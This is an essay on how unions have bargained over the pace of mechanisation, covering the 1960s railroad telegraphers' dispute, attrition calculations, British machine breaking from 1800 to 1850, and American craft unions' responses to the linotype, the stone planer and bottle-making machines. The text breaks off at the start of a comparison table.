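# Trade unions and the pace of automation: what two centuries of bargaining over machines say about negotiating AI at work

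## How the pace of automation becomes a subject of bargaining

A trade union is an organisation through which workers deal with their employer as a group. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, in their 1894 history of British unions, defined it as "a continuous association of wage earners" for maintaining or improving the conditions of their working lives. An economist is more likely to see a cartel that sells labour. *Trade Unions* (Brown, 2018) describes a view between the two, which starts from a shortage of jobs. If a district has 100 jobs and 101 people looking for work, the person left over can offer to work for less, the others have to match the offer, and wages can fall to subsistence level. To avoid this, union members agree not to underbid one another.

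Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer, or a group of employers, and an organisation that represents the workers. The International Labour Organization's convention on the subject applies the term to negotiations about working conditions, terms of employment and relations between the two sides. They usually bargain over pay and hours, but since the early nineteenth century workers have also bargained over whether an employer brings in machines, how fast, who operates them and who bears the loss when they replace people.

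A craft union's members do one kind of work, such as typesetting. An industrial union represents all the occupations in an industry or plant. Macmillan's *Labor Unions and Collective Bargaining*, a textbook chapter, gives the American car workers' union as an example. When a machine makes one skill useless, an industrial union can try to move the displaced workers into other jobs and keep them as members, but a craft union may not survive. Peitchinis (1983), in *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes*, quotes a spokesman for Canadian locomotive firemen who complained in the 1950s that the railway expected them to "see their craft die and their organization disappear". Peitchinis thought that the two sides could probably have agreed on what would happen to the men's jobs with limited conflict, but the same settlement would have dissolved the union, which few unions accept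 willingly.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Employers seldom offer to slow a machine down, so a union needs some way to make refusal damaging to them. Schmalz (2025), in *The power resources approach*, sorts workers' power into structural (roughly, their place in production), associational (their organisation), institutional (the law) and societal (public support). Structural power is the ability to withhold labour. FES, a German political foundation, notes that workers may have it because their skills are hard to replace or they occupy a strategic position.

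The Order of Railroad Telegraphers, an American union of station agents, telegraph operators and signal-tower staff, drew on both the strike and the law. In December 1957 it asked the Chicago and North Western Railway for a one-sentence rule: the railroad would abolish no existing telegrapher's position without the union's agreement. The railroad answered that the law did not oblige it to discuss such a rule, and when the union called a strike the railroad went to court. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that the railroad did have to bargain over the demand and that federal courts could not forbid the strike. A duty to bargain is not a duty to agree, however, and by 1962 the two sides were no closer. President Kennedy then appointed three neutral investigators, whose findings, Emergency Board No. 147's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962), are among the most careful discussions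 of adoption pace that any labour dispute has produced. (Adoption pace is how quickly a workplace or industry puts a new technology into use after it becomes available.)

Fear of a strike is one reason employers sign. TIME's *Railroads* reported that in October 1961 the Southern Pacific, a much richer railroad facing the same demand from the same union, "virtually guaranteed" its telegraphers' jobs until retirement or death "rather than take a strike". Employers have other reasons too. Peitchinis found managers coming to realise that new equipment runs well below its potential when the people around it lack the knowledge or the will to use it. Sometimes the union can also offer support for something else the employer wants. In March 2026 the American Train Dispatchers Association endorsed Union Pacific's proposed merger with Norfolk Southern on reaching a job-security pact, according to Progressive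 Railroading's *UP, dispatchers union reach post-merger job security pact* (2026).

Workers with a scarce skill have leverage only until the machine that replaces it is running. Peitchinis's respondents mostly waited for a change before trying to negotiate about it, and Peitchinis concluded that by then there was little left to win.

### Whether, how fast and on what terms

Disputes over machines combine three questions: whether an employer adopts a technology, how fast, and on what terms for the workers. The telegraphers said they did not dispute the first, and told the board that in 76 years they had never tried to prevent a technological change. They objected to the pace, because the North Western had cut its telegrapher positions by 36.9 percent between 1955 and 1960, compared with about 20 percent across the large American railroads. The railroad had been willing from the outset to discuss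 protection for displaced employees. But it objected to anything that affected the pace, whether a veto, an annual percentage limit or a promise to cut jobs no faster than employees left, and called all of these a "job freeze".

Emergency Board No. 147 rejected that label, since the parties could still abolish jobs by agreement, but it also rejected the union's rule. It reasoned that control over the rate of job cuts must involve some control over how fast the railroad became more efficient. The North Western had been remarkably inefficient in 1956 and had catching up to do, so holding it to the industry's average would have preserved jobs with no work in them. Emergency Board No. 148's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962), from a parallel inquiry into the New York Central, added a procedural objection. That board thought the union might well use a veto responsibly, but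 it would judge what was responsible from its own point of view, and the railroad would have no neutral body to appeal to.

The telegraphers struck the North Western for a month and then went to arbitration, in which a neutral person makes a binding decision. TIME's *Public Policy* reported that the railroad had to discuss proposed layoffs but kept the final decision, so the union got no veto and no limit on pace. The union did rather well on layoff terms, winning 90 days' notice and, for telegraphers who lost their jobs, 60 percent of annual earnings for up to five years.

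American labour law distinguishes between bargaining over the decision to automate and bargaining over its effects. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, advises transit companies with union contracts that they may have to do either or both.

Only a minority of unions seem to oppose new technology outright. Peitchinis wrote to 325 Canadian unions around 1979 and could classify the policies of 54. Of these, 23 accepted new technology on conditions, eight opposed it, and most of the others were resigned to it or in favour. These proportions are rough, because unions with no strong feelings may not have replied.

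### The instruments

A technology clause is a contract term covering notice, negotiation, limits or compensation when an employer introduces new technology. Many of the examples below come from *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge 2020), a catalogue of American contracts since the 1940s.

- *Veto.* Some contracts in education left it to the employees to decide whether to adopt a technology.
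- *Advance notice.* Marriott's hotel workers won 165 days' warning of new technology in 2018, while the contract of HSAA, a Canadian health-care union, promises "as much advance notice as possible".
- *Phased introduction.* The Southern Pacific agreed to close no more than five station agencies a year without the telegraphers' consent.
- *Manning rule*, which fixes how many workers a task or machine must have. A 1937 agreement put a fireman on every American diesel-electric locomotive, although a diesel has no fire to feed.
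- *Jurisdiction clause*, which reserves certain work, or a new machine, for the union's members. UPS promised the Teamsters in 2018 that their members would get any new tasks that technology created in their line of work.
- *No-layoff guarantee.* Union Pacific's 2026 pact rules out layoffs of Norfolk Southern dispatchers for merger or automation reasons, provided that the regulator approves the merger.
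- *Retraining.* BellSouth and the Communications Workers of America committed themselves in 2015 to retraining employees as data technicians.
- *Severance.* Under a 1936 agreement, described in TIME's *Transport*, railroad workers who lost their jobs in a consolidation could choose between a lump sum and instalments.
- *Shorter hours.* Some contracts keep pay level while members work fewer hours, so that the remaining work employs more of them.
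- *A share of the savings.* Some contracts raise wages when a machine lets fewer people do the work, and the Pacific longshore agreement of 1960 exchanged freedom to mechanise for an employer-paid fund.

Unions have wanted these clauses more often than they have won them. About 53 percent of Peitchinis's respondents had negotiated advance notice, 36 percent retraining and 27 percent severance pay. Only three unions reported guaranteed employment. Even the strongest guarantees usually expire. Public Services International's *Digital Bargaining Hub*, a collection of clauses for public-sector unions, describes its best protections against dismissal as time-limited. The number of examples keeps growing, most recently with AI contracts. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 agreements and gathered technology provisions from more than 175.

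### The arithmetic of attrition

Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who quit, retire or die. Suppose that a machine cuts a 1,000-person workforce's labour need by 40 percent, to 600, and that 5 percent of the remaining staff leave each year. If the employer hires nobody, 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ people are left after *n* years, and that number reaches 600 when

n = ln(0.6) / ln(0.95) ≈ 10 years.

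Nobody loses a job. If the employer instead wants to be down to 600 workers in two years, attrition will cover only part of the reduction, and the employer will have to lay people off to achieve the rest.

| Net shrinkage per year | Years to reach 600 without layoffs | Staff left after two years | Layoffs in a two-year rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 20.2 | 951 | 351 |
| 5 percent | 10.0 | 903 | 303 |
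| 10 percent | 4.8 | 810 | 210 |

The top row corresponds to a rule that the United Auto Workers negotiated at Ford and General Motors in the 1980s, under which, Kresge recounts, the company kept one position for every two people who left. If 5 percent leave each year, the workforce shrinks by 2.5 percent a year. The Southern Pacific's limit was similarly strict. It allowed cuts no faster than attrition and no more than 2 percent a year from a base of 1,000 positions. That is at most 20 jobs a year, so a cut of 400 would take at least twenty years.

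A 2 percent cap adds protection even when job cuts are already limited to attrition, because insecurity and pressure from employers can raise the attrition rate. Telegraphers were leaving the North Western at about 9 percent a year, against 4 to 5 percent in the railroad industry. The union blamed insecurity, since people who expect to lose their job, or to have to move house for the next one, leave early. Emergency Board No. 148 reached much the same conclusion about the New York Central. Peitchinis heard of managers who promised to cut jobs no faster than attrition and then assigned displaced workers to bad jobs in bad conditions so that they would quit. In the table, raising the attrition rate from 5 to 10 percent halves the time that the promise protects anyone.

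The sum also assumes that people leave the places where the machine has removed the work, which they often don't. Because seniority rules tied each person to a district, the New York Central hired 333 new telegraphers between 1958 and 1962 while others on the same railroad were short of work.

Attrition is the gentlest method for incumbent workers, meaning those already employed when the technology arrives, but it takes openings away from future applicants. At 5 percent turnover, an employer with a stable workforce of 1,000 hires 50 people a year, or 500 in a decade. Under attrition alone, it hires no one until the decade is over. With the two-year rollout, 303 incumbents lose their jobs, but from the third year the employer needs 30 replacements a year, which makes 240 openings by the end of year ten. The telegraphers told the board that they also owed a duty to their members' "future replacements",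 which was one of their arguments for regulating the number of positions as well as protecting the people in them.

Attrition also costs the employer money. If the machine could do the work from the first day, ten years of attrition at 5 percent would mean paying wages for roughly 1,800 worker-years of unneeded labour. Laying off all 400 workers at once on the North Western's terms would cost at most three years' pay each, or 1,200 worker-years' pay in all. These figures are crude because surplus workers usually produce something and few people would draw the full five years of benefit. But they suggest why a railroad might concede generous terms and still fight any limit on pace. The terms also affect the pace, because an employer who owes three years' pay for each layoff has a reason to wait for a resignation.

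### When an earlier agreement is a guide

The telegraphers asked Emergency Board No. 147 to give them a veto or, failing that, to copy the Southern Pacific agreement, which they regarded as a precedent for the whole industry. The union had originally demanded the same rule of both railroads. The board refused to carry over the agreement's limits on job cuts, but it was willing to recommend similar notice, pay protection and retraining.

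It reasoned that the circumstances behind the demand differed on the two railroads. A principal grievance on the Southern Pacific had been that managers were giving telegraphers' work to other crafts, which was hardly an issue on the North Western. The North Western was cutting jobs mainly by putting two or more neighbouring stations under a single agent. Its stations stood 8 to 10 miles apart because a nineteenth-century farmer had to be able to deliver a wagonload of grain and get home the same day, but trucks, telephones and paved roads had left many agents with very little to do. The Southern Pacific did not combine stations and had nearly finished closing the ones it meant to close. It had also exempted its main labour-saving technology, centralised traffic control, which stood to remove 60 or more positions, so the cap restricted it very little. The North Western still planned to eliminate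 about 70 agents' positions under the contract in dispute, which would have taken fourteen years at five a year. The Southern Pacific was also earning around $50 million a year, while the North Western had lost money in two of the previous four years.

The union replied, reasonably, that the average rate across many railroads, with different terrain and traffic, reflected the industry's collective judgment of a proper pace. Emergency Board No. 148 gave that argument some weight but rejected it, because an average describes no particular railroad and the Southern Pacific's 2 percent was a bargain between two parties who knew their own interests. The boards may have given too little credit to the union's need for an outside yardstick, but their method is still the right one for using an old agreement as a model for AI. Workers who lose tasks to a language model may complain, as the station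 agents did, that jobs are disappearing too fast. Anyone who wants to carry over a cap or an attrition promise first has to show that the jobs are disappearing for similar reasons, that turnover is high enough to absorb a similar share of the cuts, that the employer can afford the delay, and that the workers can still stop production if it refuses.

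## Petitions and machine breaking in Britain, 1800–1850

British textile workers fought over the pace of mechanisation while collective bargaining was largely illegal. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 allowed magistrates to jail workers who acted together to raise pay or shorten hours. Parliament repealed both Acts in 1824, but passed a stricter law in 1825 after a wave of strikes. The 1825 law still allowed workers to meet to agree on wages and hours, so the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* goes too far in describing it as having "much the same effect" as the old Acts. Unions did not gain full legal recognition until 1871.

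Workers bargained despite the legal risk. Rule's *British Trade Unionism, 1750-1850* finds that trades were organised by the early eighteenth century, when clubs of craftsmen already supported members who travelled from town to town for work. Workers often sent anonymous threats because a named delegate risked prosecution. Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006) treats such letters as an ordinary stage of negotiation, since they stated a demand without revealing who was making it. Some agreements were also made openly, as in May 1805, when 139 hosiers (merchants who gave out stocking work to knitters in the East Midlands) accepted a common list of prices.

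### The cloth finishers go to Parliament

Croppers, also called shearmen, finished woollen cloth by raising its loose surface fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanised the raising, and the shearing frame mechanised the cutting. The croppers had unusual legal grounds for opposing the gig mill, because a statute from the reign of Edward VI (1547–53) prohibited it. Other old laws limited the number of looms in one building and required apprenticeships. If Parliament had enforced the gig-mill ban, the croppers would have had something close to a veto over the machine.

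The two sides had already argued over an earlier machine, which prepared wool for spinning. In *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers*, which the Leeds newspapers printed in 1786, the workers complained that the machine had put thousands of them out of work and left them unable to bring their children up in a trade. The Leeds merchants answered in 1791, in *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants*, that they depended on exports and that their foreign competitors paid half as much for labour.

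In 1806 both sides of the industry petitioned the House of Commons. Gloucestershire weavers complained, according to Hansard, that employers broke the old laws "under the pretence of their being obsolete" and then asked Parliament to repeal them. Yorkshire's small manufacturers, who worked at home with their families and a few journeymen, agreed that the laws no longer suited a trade full of machinery, but wanted better regulation to replace them. Many of them feared that factories would turn them into wage earners.

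The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) dismissed the fear that factories would displace domestic clothiers. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, and the factories that alarmed people made no more than 8,000 pieces a year. The committee said it would have opposed a legal limit even if factories had been spreading, because the free use of one's capital was every Briton's "birthright". It was right about 1806, but factories did eventually displace the domestic clothiers. The committee also declined to recommend enforcing the gig-mill ban. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older general history, the committee's inquiry did not cover shearing frames because they were a new invention that the old statutes did not mention. Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809.

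There is little evidence that the croppers ever asked employers to bring in machines gradually and find other work for the men, or to pay a tax on machine-dressed cloth into a fund for the unemployed. Popular accounts often credit them with this milder programme, but E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) mentions both ideas only as suggestions in circulation, and Randall's narrative of the Yorkshire conflict includes no such offer. There is better evidence of an attempt to bargain over pace in the cotton trade, where people tried in early 1812 to get manufacturers to agree to limits on steam looms. Randall reports that these attempts failed but does not give the terms.

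### The Luddites

The attacks that made Ned Ludd famous began near Nottingham in early 1811, and new technology played only a small part in them. Framework knitters rented their stocking frames, often from the hosiers who employed them, and their rent stayed the same while piece rates fell. They also objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth made on wide frames. Wide frames had been used for years to make other goods. They took less skill to work, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices with little training.

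At first the knitters only removed a part from the frames they objected to, which stopped production without lasting damage. When the hosiers would not compromise, a crowd at the village of Arnold broke fifty frames in one night. Two weeks later a public meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices. The arrangement held over the summer but collapsed when trade worsened in the autumn, and the attacks resumed. In November the hosiers moved their prices closer to what the knitters wanted, and some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair. The knitters published an address of thanks that listed the firms that had signed, implying that those firms' frames were now safe. Violence subsided, but many other hosiers ignored the agreement, and within weeks the knitters were breaking frames again.

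Parliament responded in early 1812 by making frame breaking punishable by death. The knitters formed a committee and petitioned for a law to regulate their trade, and the House of Lords rejected the resulting bill in July.

In Yorkshire the croppers opposed the machine itself. A few large manufacturers had installed shearing frames from 1807 onwards. When the war with France and a trade dispute with America depressed sales, small master dressers could not compete by hand and reluctantly bought frames too. From February 1812 bands of croppers with blackened faces went from workshop to workshop around Huddersfield, and by early April most of the small masters had either taken their frames down or had them smashed. The croppers smashed one man's frame even though he had already dismantled it, but they left his hand shears alone.

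Only the big mills remained as targets. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and had soldiers sleeping there. When a large force attacked on 12 April, the defenders drove it off and fatally wounded two of the attackers. Randall thinks the croppers' position became hopeless at this point. They could frighten a small dresser into giving up his frame, but he would lose his business as long as Cartwright kept his own. Later that month assassins killed another large mill owner, William Horsfall, and the movement turned from breaking machines to stealing weapons.

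Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam looms during the same spring, amid food riots and radical politics. In their largest success, they burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms. Scattered frame breaking continued in the Midlands until 1816.

### "Collective bargaining by riot"

The government used 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. The Luddites' defeat encouraged a belief that machine breaking was pointless. Hobsbawm (1952) disputed this belief in *The machine breakers*. He distinguished attacks on machines that workers hated from attacks on machines that were simply the employer's property. He called the second kind, which was older and more common, "collective bargaining by riot".

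Hobsbawm argues that breaking machines could stop work where a strike might fail. Knitters and weavers worked in scattered cottages, had no strike fund and could not easily stop a hungry neighbour from taking their work. Breaking a loom or pit engine guaranteed a stoppage even if others were willing to work. His best evidence is an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk, who explained that one firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because most of its knitters owned their frames. Most other firms controlled their workers by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought frame breaking was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms.

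Hobsbawm also gave examples of what rioting and machine breaking had won. Weavers who rioted in the west of England got something like a collective contract in 1727, with Parliament's approval, and miners in the north-east who burned pit machinery in the 1740s got a sizeable raise. He claimed only that these tactics worked at least as well as anything else available to such groups before national unions existed.

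Historians have accepted much of Hobsbawm's idea, but it fits some cases better than others. It fits Nottingham, where the knitters named a price and spared those who paid it. The croppers wanted the frames gone and, as far as the records show, named no price. *The Industrial Revolution* interprets the frame breaking in both trades as revenge on employers, which is hard to reconcile with the knitters' published list of firms but more plausible for the murder of Horsfall. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, objects that an emphasis on riot obscures quieter methods, such as threats and grumbling. The National Archives' *Record revealed* likewise describes Luddites who drew up formal petitions and wrote to officials. This objection seems only to widen Hobsbawm's idea, since petitions and threats are also ways of bargaining. A more serious difficulty is that a bargain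 has to bind somebody, and the Nottingham agreements did not.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers carried out the largest wave of machine breaking. Threshing grain by hand to separate it from the husks provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-powered one by ten. Between 1830 and 1832, more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties in the name of a fictitious Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

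Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, mostly notices of farms for sale or lease and makers' lists of customers, and added machines recorded in government farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in those without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with one. With controls for population density, occupations and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

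Such a comparison can mislead because farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, something that affects the number of machines but should not otherwise affect riots. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soils. Going from no heavy clay to all heavy clay lowered the number of recorded machines in a parish by 0.034 and the number of riots by 0.218. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 6.4 riots per machine.

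That estimate is implausibly high if taken literally, probably because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement. If the same share went unrecorded everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large. The method also assumes that light-soil parishes were not more riotous for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and unrest before 1830, which is reassuring, although they had only 679 earlier incidents to study.

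The association between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less common land, so that labourers could still keep a cow or some sheep. These comparisons are only suggestive because they do not use the soil instrument.

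Whether the riots slowed adoption is less certain. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017), reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published article does not test this. Hobsbawm thought the labourers had been the most effective machine breakers, since threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Many farmers seem not to have wanted them back. Some had put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates in many places had advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded the magistrates. The radical journalist William Cobbett had defended machinery in 1816, but by 1831 he was arguing that threshing machines did not pay.

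### The handloom weavers

Cotton handloom weavers were far more numerous than croppers and never won negotiated terms. Economic historians commonly use estimates going back to the statistician G. H. Wood, which put the weavers' average earnings at over 20 shillings a week around 1805 and about 6 shillings in 1830. There were still around 240,000 weavers in the 1820s, but about 43,000 by 1850. Both the earnings and the numbers of weavers are approximate.

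Much of the fall in handloom weavers' wages came before the power loom. According to Randall, piece rates were already dropping by the time the power loom became economically viable around 1811, and even then it was viable only for coarse calico. Weaving was easy to learn and no one controlled entry to the trade, so newcomers kept arriving while pay fell. The Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers* recounts that when a financial crisis and a slump in cotton struck, weavers in east Lancashire rose up in April 1826 and destroyed power looms. The Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (1827) described the change to power looms as "in gradual but certain progress".

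The number of weavers fell gradually, from 240,000 to 43,000 over about 25 years, or roughly 7 percent a year. In principle, attrition could have absorbed most of the decline. But the weavers had no one who could negotiate a limit on newcomers or protect the pay of those who stayed, so the slow pace alone did not secure them an income.

### Adoption pace without a recognised negotiator

Machine breakers sometimes delayed the use of machines. After two attacks on its Middleton mill in April 1812, Daniel Burton and Sons announced that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses. In Wiltshire, where shearmen had burned barns and attacked mills in 1802, petitioners recalled in 1816 that Trowbridge had had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war but that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". That suggests a delay of more than a decade,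 though the war may have contributed.

Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate the workers' influence from the employers' own reluctance to mechanise. New machines were expensive and often barely profitable, and many small masters bought them only because a competitor had. Threats probably worked best on these masters, who had little to lose by waiting. They worked poorly on an owner like Cartwright, who had staked his business on machinery and could call on the army. Violence could therefore affect which firms mechanised first, and perhaps by how many years, but it could not make all the firms in a trade mechanise at the same pace.

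A recognised union might have done better at Nottingham, where many hosiers were willing to negotiate. In December 1811 they offered to consider the knitters' grievances if the disorder ended. No one had the authority to promise this on the workers' behalf, and the employers had no way to make the remaining hosiers pay the agreed prices. Later craft unions were better able to make commitments for their members and enforce agreed prices, and they mostly tried to control new machines rather than keep them out.

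## Craft unions and new machines, 1880–1930

By the 1890s many skilled trades in Britain and America had unions that could sign an agreement and hold their members to it. Webb and Webb, in *Industrial Democracy* (1897), found few British unions that still tried to keep machines out. Most argued about who would work the new machine and at what price. The Webbs advised handworkers to insist on their standard rate, even if hand work shrank to whatever the machine did badly. The handloom weavers had accepted ever lower prices without stopping the power loom, while hand papermakers had refused to cut their prices and kept a small, well-paid trade in expensive paper.

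American printers, stonecutters and bottle blowers soon faced the same choice. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) followed four machines through these trades and estimated how many workers each could have replaced and how many it did. He studied the "displacement of skill", meaning the loss of the chance to sell a skill at the wage it would have earned without the machine. A bottle blower who became a labourer in the same factory was displaced in this sense, although he still had a job.

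### The printers claim the linotype

In 1887 a compositor still set type by hand, letter by letter, much as in the sixteenth century. The linotype, which cast type from a keyboard, set 4,000 to 6,000 ems (a printer's unit of type) an hour, while a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000. Manufacturers built 57 linotypes for the United States and Canada in 1890 and 1,076 in 1895. About 7,500 were running there by January 1904.

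The International Typographical Union chose its policy while there were fewer than 100 typesetting machines, most of them on trial. In 1888 it advised its local unions to recognise the machines and seek the work for their members at hand compositors' earnings. In 1889 it made a binding rule that only trained printers could run them, at wages set by the local union. The locals then helped employers find operators. They accepted lower pay, under "learners' scales", for the weeks in which a printer was mastering the keyboard, and several large locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Until 1903 the union kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely. Apprentices learned faster than the displaced men, most of whom had to learn the linotype or leave the trade.

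Some compositors wanted to compete by working for less. The union's president, W. B. Prescott, told its 1894 convention that this would require pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, and that at such wages "a better living could be secured at almost any unskilled vocation". The locals rarely lowered the hand rates.

Barnett calculated the potential displacement by assuming that one operator replaced four hand compositors, that the average machine had 1.5 operators because many ran for two or three shifts, and that operators worked 20 percent fewer hours than compositors had:

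7,500 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 36,000 hand compositors.

The actual loss was much smaller. In 15 New York offices that had installed 293 linotypes by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. Many of the compositors had become machine operators. Cheap typesetting also led publishers to print bigger newspapers, and after 1897 the growth in demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved. The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when a business depression added to unemployment. In several cities the union locals limited members to five days a week so that others could have some work. Older men who had specialised in setting plain text suffered most, because many could not work the machine fast enough.

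Most compositors who became linotype operators worked eight hours a day, compared with about ten for hand compositors, and they earned at least as much per day. Publishers hardly resisted the shorter day because they needed their largest staff in the last hours before going to press, and the linotype made it affordable to have more people working then.

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited this outcome to the union's strength. Barnett thought the union had helped but that the machine mattered more. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone they liked, also chose printers. A linotype operator needed almost everything a compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the case, and had to apply that knowledge faster. Barnett also noted that women made up only 5 percent of machine operators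 but 15 percent of all printers. This is weaker evidence than the hiring choices of non-union offices, since the union controlled most of the machine jobs and its own rules could have kept women out. The printers kept their claim to typesetting until computers took over the work.

### The stonecutters fight the planer

The stone-planer smoothed building stone and cut mouldings, work that skilled men had done with hammer and chisel. It spread quickly after 1895, especially around the limestone quarries of Bedford, Indiana. The Chicago stonecutters' union first tried to limit its use. In 1896 the union struck and won an agreement that planers would run only eight hours a day and that stonecutters would gradually replace the labourers who operated them. The union's secretary later admitted that the agreement had done little good, because "the contractors simply put in more planers". In 1898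 the union struck for ten weeks and won a manning rule requiring two hand cutters for each single planer and four for each double one. In June 1899 it stopped the planers altogether, and machinery worth more than $100,000 stood idle until after a citywide building strike in 1900.

A ban on planers in one city had little effect if builders could order planed stone from another. In 1900 the national union, the Journeymen Stone Cutters' Association, therefore forbade shipments of planed stone into any city that had got rid of its planers. Enforcing this rule would have required branches near the quarries to turn down work that the planer had brought them. They tended to finish the stone before finding out where it was going, and to express regret afterwards. The union rewrote the rule several times and repealed it in 1908, by 957 votes to 521.

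Employers had meanwhile organised against the restrictions. They supported a rival national union that accepted unrestricted use of machinery, and they sent its members to replace strikers. The older union made peace in 1913 by giving up its claims over planers and shipments, although a few branches kept local control. St Louis held out longest, with no planers from 1900 to 1915, because other building unions there made it hard for contractors to use machine-cut stone.

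By 1915 about 1,000 stone-planing machines were doing the work of 7,000 or 8,000 hand cutters. These machines, pneumatic tools and diamond saws had together probably displaced half of a trade that had numbered 20,000 to 25,000 in 1900. The price of Bedford stone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta and did not buy more stone.

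The union might have done somewhat better by claiming the planer for its members from the start. It did not adopt that policy nationally until 1902, when employers already had trained labourers running the machines, and its branches were reluctant to admit those labourers as members. Barnett doubted that claiming the planer earlier would have saved many jobs, since there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters. The remaining stonecutters did better than he expected. Their hourly wages rose about 21 percent between 1890 and 1907, only slightly less than granite cutters' wages did, though bricklayers' wages rose over 40 percent.

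### The bottle blowers and three kinds of machine

The first important bottle machines were semi-automatic. One worker gathered molten glass and another ran a machine that pressed and blew it into shape. Two men could make 4,300 quart jars a day, compared with 3,600 for three hand blowers. By 1905 there were 250 of these machines in America, enough to replace about 1,500 blowers in a trade that had started with about 6,000. But almost nobody had to leave the trade, because demand for bottles was growing rapidly for reasons unrelated to the machines, and the number of hand blowers rose to 9,000.

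The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association at first tried competing on price. In 1896 it refused a 25 percent cut in the piece rate for hand-made fruit jars, but in 1898 it accepted a 45 percent cut after a leading manufacturer started up a plant with non-union men. The manufacturer brought in machines the next year anyway. The union then refused further cuts and focused on getting its members jobs operating the machines. Another union, the Flint Glass Workers, claimed the same jobs, and employers used the rivalry to keep wages down. The first blowers to become machine operators probably earned about half as much as before. By 1905, better machines and more practice had raised the average operator's pay to the hand blower's level.

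The fully automatic Owens machine came into use around 1905. It sucked glass from the furnace and needed only an attendant to watch it. The Owens company put the machine's labour cost for a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. Attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while hand blowers made about seven dollars a day. The blowers' union did not make a general claim to the attendants' jobs, which were few and paid far too little.

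In 1909, with 3,000 blowers out of work, the union adopted a policy of dividing the work among three shifts, taking fewer apprentices, encouraging employers to use semi-automatic machines instead of the Owens, and accepting lower piece rates on bottles that the Owens machine could make. It agreed to cuts in 1909, 1912 and 1914, which on some bottles totalled more than a third. Even if the whole $1.47 had fallen by a third, hand labour would still have cost nearly ten times as much as labour on the Owens machine. The machine itself was expensive, so the gap in total cost was smaller, but Barnett found that the cuts had no appreciable effect on displacement. The union's president, Denis Hayes, had never expected them to stop the machine. He and the other leaders agreed to them mainly because the annual wage conference with employers would otherwise have collapsed, and they would have lost their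 chance of enforcing any terms.

The Owens machine took about twelve years to reach nearly half of national bottle output, and the union had little to do with the delay. The patent owners licensed only selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle, and engineers needed years to adapt the machine to small bottles. Customers who wanted small orders of specially shaped bottles also kept buying from hand factories.

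Even so, the blowers gained less from the delay than they could have, because new people kept entering the trade. After a year an apprentice made about as many bottles as a qualified blower but received half the piece rate, so employers wanted as many apprentices as they could get. In 1907, just before a slump, they persuaded the union to raise the limit from one apprentice for every fifteen blowers to one for every ten. In 1913 the union won a rule that apprentices would receive 75 percent of the full rate, which largely removed the incentive to take them on. Barnett thought adopting this rule earlier would have kept at least a thousand men out of a shrinking trade.

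In 1905 the industry employed about 9,000 hand blowers and 1,000 semi-automatic operators. By 1917 there were about 2,000 of each. Hand blowers' average pay had fallen from about seven dollars a day to six, while union wage rates across American trades had risen by 27 percent since 1907.

A third type of machine, which fed glass automatically into the moulds, then replaced most of the semi-automatic ones. This time the union claimed the attendants' jobs. Agreements from 1918 gave its members preference, and about a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic operators moved to the new machines. The work still required little skill, but labourers, who had earned between a quarter and a third of a blower's pay in 1905, earned about half by 1917. Employers were willing to pay a little extra for experienced men, who accepted a little less than before.

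### Why the outcomes differed

Barnett thought the amount of skill displaced depended on how fast the machine spread, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much demand grew as prices fell, how many workers the machine replaced, and how useful the old skill still was.

| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Use of the old skill on the machine | Demand for the product | Skilled workers displaced |
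|---|---|---|---|---|
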